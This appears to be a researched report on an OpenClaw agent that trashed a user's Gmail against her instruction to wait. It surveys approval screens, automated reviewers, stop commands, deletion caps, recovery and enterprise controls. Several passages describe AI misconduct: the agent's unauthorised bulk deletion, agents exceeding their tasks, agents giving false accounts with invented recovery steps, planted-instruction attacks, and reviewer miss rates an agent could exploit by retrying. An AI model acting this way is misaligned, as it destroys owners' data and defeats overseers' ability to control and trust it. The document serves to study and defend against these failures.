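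People's own accounts are a little more encouraging. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that using an agent to save time makes no sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

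But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests, and 69.2% said they were less likely to approve deletion. People probably overstate their diligence in surveys, but these answers still suggest they would pay more attention to a request to delete mail than to most others, as long as it didn't arrive among hundreds of requests to search.

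### Two hundred requests or one list

Suppose the agent tries to trash 200 messages and the gate requires Yue's approval for each one. At five seconds per request, which is just enough to read a sender and a subject line, she would spend about 17 minutes responding. She could have cleared the inbox herself in that time, so the agent would have saved her no time.

She can approve a list of 200 messages with a single decision, but she may miss mistakes in it. Suppose she would want to keep four of the messages, scattered at random through the list, and she reads only the first 20 lines before approving. She has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the four. If she does see one, the others will probably still be deleted.

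But separate requests may be no safer. If her attention faded as much as Anthropic's testers' did, she would approve 19 out of every 20 mistakes after the fiftieth request and spend 17 minutes on the approvals.

A better list would help more than additional requests. The software could group messages by sender, so that 150 newsletters take up six lines, and put mail from people Yue has written to at the top. It can do both from the addresses, without relying on the model's judgement. She could then spend most of her time on the messages she might regret losing.

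Some evidence suggests that people take one large decision more seriously than many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its individual requests. The comparison is imperfect, since people may reject a plan just to get a better one.

#### Acts that can and can't be undone

Zhong and colleagues propose using both kinds of approval. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area, and the user reviews them together at the end, before any reach the real files. It requires approval beforehand only for acts that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less with it. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents detected and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still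 reject the changes in the other 3.

Gmail has no such holding area, but the same division works for mail:

- **Archiving** is easy to reverse, so the agent could archive a batch and show the owner a list afterwards with a button to undo it.
- **Moving mail to the trash** is reversible for 30 days. One list is enough, and the owner should see it first, because an owner who overlooks a mistake may not miss the message until it has gone.
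- **Permanent deletion and sending** can't be undone, so each needs its own request. These requests have to be rare, or the owner will stop reading them too.

In Zhong and colleagues' reports, about one user in ten noticed the harm only later, among cases where it was known when users noticed.

### Clearer requests

People might refuse more of the wrong actions if the requests explained them better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens. The 80 volunteers, 20 per screen, each made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set.

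In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

The first screen briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it quoted the restriction at the top and stated in one place what the action would do and where the file had come from.

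| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, people did 7.9 percentage points better with it than with the full log, but the margin of error runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either screen.

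A screen of the fourth kind would have suited Yue's case well, because it would have quoted the instruction "don't action until I tell you to" above a statement such as "This will move 212 messages to the trash". But at 33 seconds per decision, 200 separate requests would take almost two hours, so the screen is practical only if each request covers a whole list of messages.

The result probably overstates how well all four screens work, because half the requests were forbidden, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert. Yue, by contrast, had seen only good results for weeks. Even with the best screen and a reason to be suspicious, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests.

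### Rules instead of requests

An owner could also answer the question once, in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, begins with the inbox incident and tests this idea on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading private messages, buying an airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

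One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the person. The remaining participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, and people helped by the model blocked 53.9%. After adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the first group and 14.5 points less than the second. Only the gap with the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

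The rules had so little effect because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

The model's results are just as discouraging for human approval. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and passed each one to the person, so any that went ahead in that group did so because someone approved them. A company that adds a good detector but sends its alerts to a hurried employee may gain very little.

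Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and some of the overreach was arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. Permanently deleting the timesheet is harder to excuse. Nobody had asked for the deletion, but 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved it, as did 17 of the 29 rule-writers who saw the request.

Yue's instruction was in effect an "ask" rule, and she might have approved a bad list as readily as these participants approved the timesheet. A "never" rule for permanent deletion would have been a firmer limit, and she would have lost nothing by it.

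Yan also suggests letting reversible actions run after a short countdown unless the person cancels them. This would work for archiving a newsletter but would protect a whole inbox poorly, because an owner who isn't looking at her phone would approve everything by default.

### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is a second model that approves or refuses an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. OpenAI added one, called Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026.

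Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Actions inside the sandbox run without review, while a person would ordinarily have to approve anything outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent reviews those requests instead, using a shortened transcript and the exact action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the transcript typically includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. The reviewer returns a decision and a reason.

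If the second model refuses an action, Codex tells the agent to find a safer way or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by another route. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer looked at the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

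The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw, a higher share than people using Claude Code did. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, and a reviewer should be judged by which requests it refuses. In OpenAI's tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far. It refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data.

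That second figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer let such actions through mostly because it judged the damage not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Such a reviewer might well let an agent trash a few hundred old newsletters.

#### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. Rules written in ordinary software first let through safe actions such as reading files. A model then gives a quick yes or no on the rest, and looks again, with more reasoning, at anything it flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for three sets of actions:

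| Test set | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked although harmless | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an overeager agent | Allowed although dangerous | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed although dangerous | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure because Yue's agent was overeager and nobody had attacked it. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The quick check alone missed far fewer dangerous actions, but would have interrupted ordinary work 20 times as often. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions. Someone guarding a mailbox might reasonably accept more interruptions to catch more dangerous actions, since deletions are a small part of the work.

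These rates can't be set against OpenAI's to find the better product, because each company used its own tests.

In Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, while the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed in only 6 cases. Having a tired person review the commands as well would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

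Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model did the grading.

Outside testers have found weaknesses in reviewers of this kind. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable because some people do read carefully, unlike the people who missed 86% of dangerous commands in testing.

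### A model judging a model

The case for enforced controls rests on the finding that a model can lose or break a typed rule. A reviewer model also works by reading text, so it may seem to have the same weakness.

A second model restores some control. The harness enforces the reviewer's refusal, so an agent can't carry on with the command as Yue's did. But the reviewer still has to judge whether to refuse, and it can get that wrong. A gate that holds every request to trash mail doesn't depend on that judgement.

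*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that using one model to guard another is circular, because whatever misleads the agent may also mislead its judge. It also argues that a user's request leaves out information that no model can supply, however capable. The paper's survey found no deployed system that trusted a model alone to decide what was safe, but the survey dates from April, before auto mode became a default. Even auto mode goes back to asking a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The argument about missing information holds up better, since nothing in Yue's chat, as far as anyone knows, told the agent which old messages she would be sorry to lose.

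The circularity objection is weaker when the reviewer has a different job and reads different text. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent working to complete a task is under pressure to treat a refusal as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to judge one action.

Anthropic separates the reviewer further from the agent. Its reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its commands. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's decision, and instructions planted in an email don't reach it directly. Yue's few sentences, a tiny part of a session full of email, would have been a large part of such a reviewer's input. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions.

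This design would have a serious drawback for email. A command that trashes messages by their IDs looks the same whether they are newsletters or tax records, so a reviewer that can't see the search results can't tell which they are. OpenAI's reviewer can see relevant results, so it could tell them apart, but those results could also expose it to planted text.

#### Losing the instruction twice

Auto mode is meant to respect limits like Yue's. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer should block deployments until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that the reviewer rereads such limits from the transcript at every check, so it can lose a limit if compaction removes the message that set it.

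Yue described this failure. In a setup like hers, the agent and the reviewer could lose the same instruction at once. Zhong and colleagues identified 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of a compacted session, so her case is not isolated.

A reviewer model might have stopped the deletions even if it had lost her instruction to wait, because it checks whether the user authorised an action, not just whether she forbade it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that a general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a particular destructive act, so the reviewer could have blocked the deletions because she hadn't asked for them.

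Auto mode's most common mistake is misjudging whether the user has consented. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier. If Yue had already allowed the agent to archive mail in her other accounts, a reviewer could easily have extended that permission to this inbox.

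An agent can also try more than once. If a reviewer missed 17% of bulk deletions, the same rate at which it missed overeager actions in coding, and each miss was independent, an agent that proposed three deletions would get at least one through 43% of the time. If the reviewer misread all three for the same reason, the chance would be closer to 17%.

If the harness pinned the owner's messages for both models, neither the agent nor the reviewer would lose the instruction to compaction.

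Ordinary rules are even more reliable. Claude Code checks an owner's "ask" and "deny" rules before a command reaches the reviewer. The reviewer can't approve a command that has its own "ask" rule, and nobody can approve one that matches a "deny" rule without changing the rule. For mail, the rules could block permanent deletion and require the owner to approve a single list of messages before they go to the trash. The second model would judge only the commands that no rule covers. Yue would then have had just one request on her phone that evening and good reason to read it.

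## Why did the stop messages fail, and could the mail be recovered?

Yue's stop messages probably failed because OpenClaw didn't recognise any of them as a command. In February it ended a run only if the owner sent one of a few exact words. It treated any other message as ordinary chat, which probably waited in a queue until the agent had finished. Yue very likely had at least a month to recover the mail.

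### The words OpenClaw recognised

On a phone, the owner types stop commands and chat messages into the same box, but the harness handles them differently. When it recognises a stop command, it ends the run without involving the model. A chat message asking the agent to stop has no effect until the model reads and follows it, as with any other typed instruction.

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change that reached users two days after Yue's posts, shows how the program had recognized stop commands until then. The whole message had to be "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The program ignored capitalization and any spaces around the message.

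Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but none of them matches a stop command in the old code. The extra word kept "STOP OPENCLAW" from matching, while the capitals made no difference. If her copy had this code, "stop" or "wait" by itself would have ended the run. "Stop!" would have failed because the code didn't ignore punctuation.

If an agent can delete things, the harness should end the run when it is unclear whether a message means stop. The owner can restart a run that ended by mistake, but she may lose her inbox if the harness misses a stop message. Exact matching is useful because some messages contain the word "stop" without asking the agent to end the run. "Stop at the first 50 newsletters", for example, is an instruction about the work, and a harness that ended the run whenever a message contained "stop" would be irritating to use.

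### The change two days later

The code change added 14 phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the program ignore punctuation at the end of a message. Its description gives "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. The change also included a test to check that "do not do that" would still count as ordinary chat.

The developers soon reversed that last decision. In the notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) lists "do not do that" as a stop phrase, along with stop words in nine other languages. The release is dated 02:59 UTC on 25 February, less than two days after Willison quoted Yue's posts. Any of Yue's three phrases would have ended a run in that version.

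Neither the code change nor the release notes mention her. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) covered the release and the deletion on the same day without connecting them. Still, the developers had very likely seen her screenshots, because they put "stop don't do anything" on the list. They evidently thought that her messages should have worked and that the old code would have missed them.

This is good evidence about the cause, but the explanation is an inference, because no outsider knows which version she ran or how she configured it.

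The current list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* contains all three of her phrases. It now includes "halt" but no longer includes "wait", so an owner who learned the February list may type "wait" as a command and send an ordinary chat message instead. Although the list is longer, it still omits natural phrases such as "Stop deleting my email".

### What happened to her other messages

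OpenClaw runs one job at a time in each conversation, so it needs a rule for messages that arrive while the agent is working. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), dated 3 January, describes several modes. Three of them matter for Yue's case:

- **Collect** holds every new message until the run ends, then gives them all to the model together. This was the default.
- **Steer** passes a new message to the model during the run, after the current tool call, and cancels the calls that were waiting behind it.
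- **Interrupt** ends the run and starts another with the new message.

Collect was probably still the default queue mode in February. OpenClaw Optimization's *streaming and queue mode*, an unsigned set of user notes from about March, reports that messages sent during a run of eight tool calls had no effect until all eight had finished. OpenClaw did not change the default to steer until late April, according to the notes for version 2026.4.29 (OpenClaw (2026)).

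If Yue used the default, the model hadn't received the stop messages she sent between 6:01 and 6:03. The harness held them in memory while the model went on clearing old mail. Ending the processes would probably have wiped that queue too, in which case the model never read them as new messages. Much of the press described a model ignoring a direct order to stop, but the case would then be no evidence of that. Josh Devon's view that the agent disregarded its instructions could still be right about the order to wait, but the stop messages wouldn't support it.

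If she had in fact switched to steer, the failure was much worse, because the harness would have passed at least one of her orders to the model between commands, and the model would have read it and continued.

Interrupt mode would have been the safest choice for this job. Any message would have ended the run, including her question at 6:00 about what the agent was doing. A new run would have started immediately with her latest message, though an agent that had lost its instruction might still have resumed deleting. In this mode, an owner can't add a remark without restarting the work, but that hardly matters for sorting old mail.

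#### What steering changed

With today's default, a message like "Do not do that" reaches the model much sooner. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness lets a running tool call finish, then skips any sequential calls that haven't started. If the calls were set to run in parallel, the whole batch runs first. The model then reads the message and decides what to do.

According to the page, such a request "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", since the model may misunderstand it or carry on. The request can also wait a long time for the running call to finish. If the agent's "Keep looping" command was a single loop, a steered message would have reached the model only after the loop had finished, when no old mail was left to protect.

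To work properly, a stop must also clear the queue. If the harness ended Yue's run while three of her messages were waiting, those messages could start a new run. The February version of "/stop" therefore also cleared the queue and ended any sub-agents (agents that the main one had started). OpenClaw's current *Command queue* page specifies that a stop for a whole session cancels the waiting messages before the active run, so that none of them can start a new run in between.

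#### Stopping during compaction

In June the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for another gap. The command "/stop" had no effect during a compaction that the owner had started by hand with "/compact", because the program hadn't registered the compaction as an active run and so found nothing to cancel.

This probably doesn't apply to Yue's case, since her compaction was automatic and she never sent "/stop". But it shows that a stop command works only on the operations programmers have connected to it. A company that depends on one should test it during a long command, a compaction and a background job, as well as while the model is writing.

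### Ways to stop an agent without the right words

An owner in a panic shouldn't have to remember a list. Several other methods don't depend on wording, though they differ in what they leave running:

| Method | Works from a phone? | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message asking the model to stop | Yes | Everything, until the model reads it and complies |
| Stop command, such as "/stop" | Yes | Commands the agent started in the background |
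| Stop button in OpenClaw's control page | Only with remote access to the page | Commands the agent started in the background |
| Ending the processes on the computer | Only with a remote login | Nothing on that computer, if the owner ends them all |
| Revoking the agent's access to Gmail | Yes | The agent, but it can no longer change the mailbox |

Stopping the agent does not cancel a request that Gmail has already accepted. If the agent has asked Gmail to trash 500 messages in one request, the owner can only restore them afterward.

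In February, OpenClaw already had a stop button on the page it serves to a web browser. But Willison described his own copy as serving that page on "localhost", an address that only works on the same computer. Yue would have needed remote access to use the button from her phone. Setting up remote access carelessly can produce exposed control pages like the hundreds that Jamieson O'Reilly found. A private network that only the owner's devices can join is safer.

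#### Background commands

A harness can report that it has cancelled a run while a program started by that run is still running. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes this problem in another toolkit for building agents. An agent's shell command can start other programs, and ending the conversation with the model doesn't stop them.

ConnectOnion's developers now start each such command as a group of processes. When a user stops a run, the software signals the whole group to exit, waits briefly, and then forces any processes still running to end. The developers' test starts a real program, sends the stop, and checks that the operating system is no longer running it. Checking only that the run is marked as interrupted would have missed the failure.

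OpenClaw's advice for stopping background commands is weak. OpenClaw advises owners on its help page to ask the agent to run a "kill" action, which presumably means that a stop phrase doesn't end these commands. If Yue's agent had put its deletion loop in the background, the loop could have kept trashing mail even after a correct "/stop", until she got the agent to end it.

She ended every process on the Mac mini, which would have stopped any such loop too. If she had closed only OpenClaw, a background command might have kept running.

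#### Revoking access

Revoking the agent's token stops the damage at Gmail instead of at the Mac mini. Once Google cancels the token, later requests fail, whether they come from the model, a sub-agent or a loop left running. The owner can revoke it in a phone's browser, on the Google Account page that lists connected apps.

Revoking the token may not stop the agent immediately, because Google can take a little while to apply the change. It also doesn't block access through a signed-in browser or to the owner's other Google accounts, where Yue's agent was already archiving mail. The owner has to go through the consent page again afterwards, but that takes only a few minutes and is worth doing when hundreds of messages are disappearing.

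Someone in Yue's position should send "/stop" first, because it is quicker than revoking access. OpenClaw confirms any stop command it recognises, so if no confirmation comes, the owner should revoke access immediately. Yue got no confirmation for any of her messages, but she couldn't have been expected to know what that meant.

In a company, giving administrators the power to revoke an agent's access helps only if the employee watching the deletions can reach one, so it makes sense to let employees cut off their own agents as well.

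### Slowing the deletions down

Stopping an agent takes time, and a limit on how fast it can delete makes that time less costly. Suppose the agent is going to trash 200 messages, starting at 6:00, and the owner ends the run at 6:05. (Nobody has published the real times at which the deletions started and ended.)

Without a cap, the agent could trash all 200 messages within seconds, because Gmail lets a program relabel up to 1,000 messages in one request. With a cap of 10 messages a minute, it would trash 50 by 6:05, leaving 150 safe, and with a cap of two a minute, it would trash 10.

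The cap has to count messages, not commands, or a single command could empty the inbox. Like an approval gate, it also has to be placed where the agent can't bypass it. Gmail limits how fast programs can send requests, but those limits exist to protect Google's servers, and trashing a few hundred messages wouldn't come near them.

A cap on messages per minute only slows the deletion. If the owner is at dinner for an hour, a cap of 10 a minute lets the agent trash all 200 messages in 20 minutes, and a cap of two a minute still lets it trash 120 before she returns. A limit on the total is stronger. If the software pauses after 20 messages until the owner agrees to continue, she can lose at most 20 while she is away.

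Caps also slow down work the owner wants. At 10 messages a minute, an approved clean-up of 5,000 would take over eight hours. That may not matter overnight, and it gives an owner who approved a list without reading it properly some time to notice and change her mind. Because people read what they approve so poorly, a cap is worth having even with an approval gate.

### Getting the mail back

If the agent reported its actions accurately, Yue had 30 days to recover the trashed messages and no deadline for the archived ones.

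Files damaged by agents are often harder to recover than email. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell from a public report whether the user got the data back, 40% involved permanent loss, including 23% in which all the affected data was gone. Another 29% took substantial effort to fix, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to fix. These figures may overstate the problem, since people are more likely to report serious losses than minor ones. But a difference from email makes sense, because a command that deletes a file usually bypasses the computer's trash folder, whereas Gmail has its own trash folder that doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the command.

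Archived mail is safer than trashed mail but may be harder to restore. The trash folder holds what the agent threw away, plus anything the owner had recently deleted herself. Messages the agent archived are mixed in with years of mail that she archived on purpose, and the ordinary Gmail view doesn't distinguish between them. To restore them, she would need the agent's searches or a list of message IDs.

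#### What a company adds

Google Workspace administrators can restore a message for 25 days after it leaves the user's trash. This gives a company about 55 days to recover mail that an agent moved to the trash, and 25 days to recover mail that the agent deleted permanently. If an employee doesn't notice the loss for two months, the mail can't be recovered unless the company has another way to restore it.

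Many companies also have retention rules, which preserve copies of messages for a set period even if the employee deletes them. Companies keep these copies mainly as evidence for lawsuits and investigations. Google's retention tool, Vault, lets an administrator search for messages and export them, but it isn't designed to restore an inbox to its earlier state. Retention therefore protects a company from permanently losing a contract, but may do little to help a salesperson get back to work quickly.

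#### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved state that the owner can return to. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS can take one after each command, so someone can see what the command changed and undo it. They found that it could keep hundreds of snapshots with negligible slowdown.

Yue would have needed a separate export to have a backup of her mail. The mail was on Google's servers, so a snapshot of the Mac mini would not have contained it. An email program that keeps a synchronised copy would not have preserved the mail either, because it copies deletions too.

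A small record is enough to undo archiving and trashing, since Gmail treats both as changes of label. Before each batch, the program that makes the changes could save each message's ID and current labels, then put those labels back if the batch had to be undone. This would take a few dozen bytes per message. Only permanent deletion requires a copy of the message itself.

### Was there an audit trail?

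OpenClaw automatically saves session transcripts as text files with one record per line, which Greyling overlooks in claiming that Yue had no audit trail. The help page that OpenClaw's developers edited in the February code change already told owners that they could open these transcripts "to review full turns". Unless Yue or the agent deleted it, her transcript should contain the agent's commands, the results, and the summary that the compaction produced.

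The harness's record of commands and results is more trustworthy than the model's own remarks in the same file. In Zhong and colleagues' reports that describe the agent's reaction to the damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. One of the false accounts included invented recovery steps.

Gmail also keeps a history of changes to each mailbox, mainly so that email programs can stay up to date, and a programmer can request it. The history shows which messages gained the trash label or lost the inbox label. It usually goes back at least a week, so it would still have covered the evening of the deletion when Yue posted. It doesn't identify who made each change, so it is more useful for repairing the inbox than for establishing who was responsible.

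Greyling's complaint is fairer if it is about the lack of a record beyond the agent's reach. Yue's agent could have altered or erased the transcript on her machine, though there is no sign that it did. A company that has to explain a deletion to a customer or a court can't rely on a record that the agent was able to edit. It needs the harness, or an intermediary, to send each entry to a separate system as the agent works, using a login that can add entries but not change them.

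That log should include each message's ID, its previous labels, the command that changed them, and any approval that released the command. Because it includes the old labels, the log can also serve as the undo list.

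## What do organisations that run such agents enforce now?

Most organisations probably enforce a ban. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), published when OpenClaw's developers announced a version for companies in September, says that most IT departments ban such agents by default. Lin bases this on feedback from organisations but gives no figures. The claim may be exaggerated, because Lin was promoting a product as the answer to those bans, but it fits the bans that Landymore reported at Meta and other companies.

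OpenAI and Anthropic give agents a great deal of access to their own systems, and both have published accounts of how they restrict those agents. The accounts show which restrictions two well-funded companies think are necessary. They are weaker evidence that the restrictions work, because both companies sell agents and publish few figures on how often their controls fail.

### Why companies ban them

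*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that such agents are insecure by default because they combine four things in one loop: untrusted inputs, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access to a computer. Yue's agent had at least three of them. It read email from strangers, ran commands without waiting for her, and had the same access to her mail as she did.

The deletion required only mailbox access and an agent that could act on its own. A company worried about accidents like hers could therefore lift its ban on agents that can read but not change anything, and keep it for the rest. Attacks are harder to rule out, since a read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it can send data out.

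Bans also prevent useful work. Lin quotes RJ Marsan, an engineer at OpenAI, on an internal agent called Androidclaw. When an alert reports a broken build (a version of the software that fails to compile or pass its tests), the agent finds the change responsible and can quickly fix it. The quote is a testimonial in a launch announcement, but the job suits an agent because software teams keep earlier versions of their code and can usually reverse a bad fix, which they can't do with an email sent to the wrong customer.

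### OpenClaw Enterprise

OpenClaw Enterprise started inside OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. Red Hat and Nvidia have since helped to develop it. It is free and open source, and companies run it on their own machines, so it does not fit neatly into Greyling's contrast between open-source tools and "enterprise-grade" ones.

The software adds a control plane, which starts agents, gives them credentials and applies the company's rules. It also lets one installation serve several groups of users while keeping them apart, whereas ordinary OpenClaw is designed for a single trusted operator.

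Lin lists four protections:

- **A hard boundary between trusted and untrusted work.** This could matter a great deal for a mailbox, depending on where the Gmail token is. If the token sits on the trusted side and the agent on the untrusted side, software on the trusted side can refuse a deletion. If the agent has the token, the boundary does nothing for the mail.
- **Sandboxing.** This protects the computer and the rest of the company's network, but not a mailbox for which the agent has a token.
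- **Fine-grained permissions.** These would have saved Yue's inbox if they can allow a search and refuse a change of label. Lin doesn't specify how fine they are.
- **Review by a language model.** This has the weaknesses of any automated reviewer, including a tendency to misjudge what the user has agreed to.

According to the announcement, a forthcoming reference architecture will show how the four fit together. Until a company has that architecture or has worked out the arrangement itself, it can't conclude from the list that the four would have stopped an agent like Yue's from trashing her mail.

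The software is also unfinished. In September it had not reached version 1.0, which Lin expected later in the year. Lin recommended it only for internal pilots, and Red Hat and OpenAI were running such pilots. Companies can replace the harness, the model and the sandbox, so they don't have to depend on one supplier, but they have more to test. Li and colleagues found that the same model caused different amounts of harm on different harnesses, so a pilot with one combination provides limited evidence about another.

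None of this changes ordinary OpenClaw, which still runs commands without asking unless the owner changes the settings. An employee who installs that version on a work laptop gets none of the new protections.

### How OpenAI restricts its own agents

Lin reports that OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its codebases and plugins. This is close to the opposite of least privilege, so OpenAI must be relying heavily on its other controls.

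*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* names five layers of control for agents that keep running between tasks: trusted control-plane services, the Codex sandbox, Auto-review, agent identity, and observability, which means records detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) had described similar controls for Codex, the company's coding agent, in May and included the settings OpenAI uses.

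#### Settings that employees can't change

OpenAI's administrators set requirements for Codex that employees cannot override. One of them allows only two sandbox modes. In the first, Codex can only read files, and in the second it can also write inside its workspace. Employees can't choose a third mode that has no sandbox.

A company can have someone who isn't in a hurry to finish the task decide what an agent can access. Better approval screens don't help when users can bypass the checks, and in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, the user has bypassed them from the start. Yue was also her own administrator, and she chose the agent's access while trying to clear an inbox.

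#### The network

OpenAI limits Codex's internet access. It allows some addresses, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

The published settings limit web searches to copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. An agent can read these copies but can't submit forms or press buttons, because it has no connection to the live site. Most research tasks lose little from this limit, apart from very recent information.

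A network rule would have helped Yue less, since an agent that sorts Gmail has to reach Gmail.

#### Rules for particular commands

OpenAI also has rules for commands that run outside the sandbox. One of its published examples lets Codex view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. Another lets it inspect the company's running services and read their logs. Both name the exact commands allowed and leave out those from the same programs that would change something. By June, an owner could write the same kind of rule for gog in OpenClaw's allowlist.

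OpenAI uses Auto-review for actions outside the sandbox that no rule allows. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review makes the company more confident about running long tasks unattended. When a person answers a request instead, they can approve the single action or every action of that type for the rest of the session. Session-wide approval is convenient but would be a mistake for deletions, because someone who carefully checked the first batch and then approved trashing for the session would not be asked about the second batch.

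#### Logs

Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed. OpenAI found that these often didn't show its security staff why an agent had acted, so its Codex logs also record the user's prompts, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and which network requests the software allowed or blocked. The logs can be sent to a central system. When a computer reports something odd, another AI agent reads the Codex logs and sends its analysis to the security team.

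Records like these would answer several of the open questions about Yue's case. They might not show whether compaction removed her instruction, because OpenAI's list of recorded events doesn't include the summaries that compaction produces. A company that runs long sessions should make sure it keeps those summaries too.

### Why Anthropic limits the damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May, divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage keeps growing because companies give more capable agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. By May such access was routine and had made Anthropic's developers more productive.

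A better model alone may therefore leave a company worse off. Suppose a new model makes half as many serious mistakes as the old one, but its owner lets it reach ten times as much data. If every mistake destroys whatever the agent can reach, the expected loss goes up fivefold. Yue's move from the toy inbox to the real one was a small example. Even if the agent stayed just as reliable, the risk rose because she had much more to lose.

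A better model may also fail in ways that are harder to foresee. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more surprising ways to finish a task, and that these often get past limits no one had written down. If so, a company can't rely only on rules against the failures of last year's model.

Anthropic sees some value in defences that depend on the model. On a benchmark of planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. In an accident, no attacker is adapting to the defence, but a long inbox clean-up still gives an agent many chances to go wrong.

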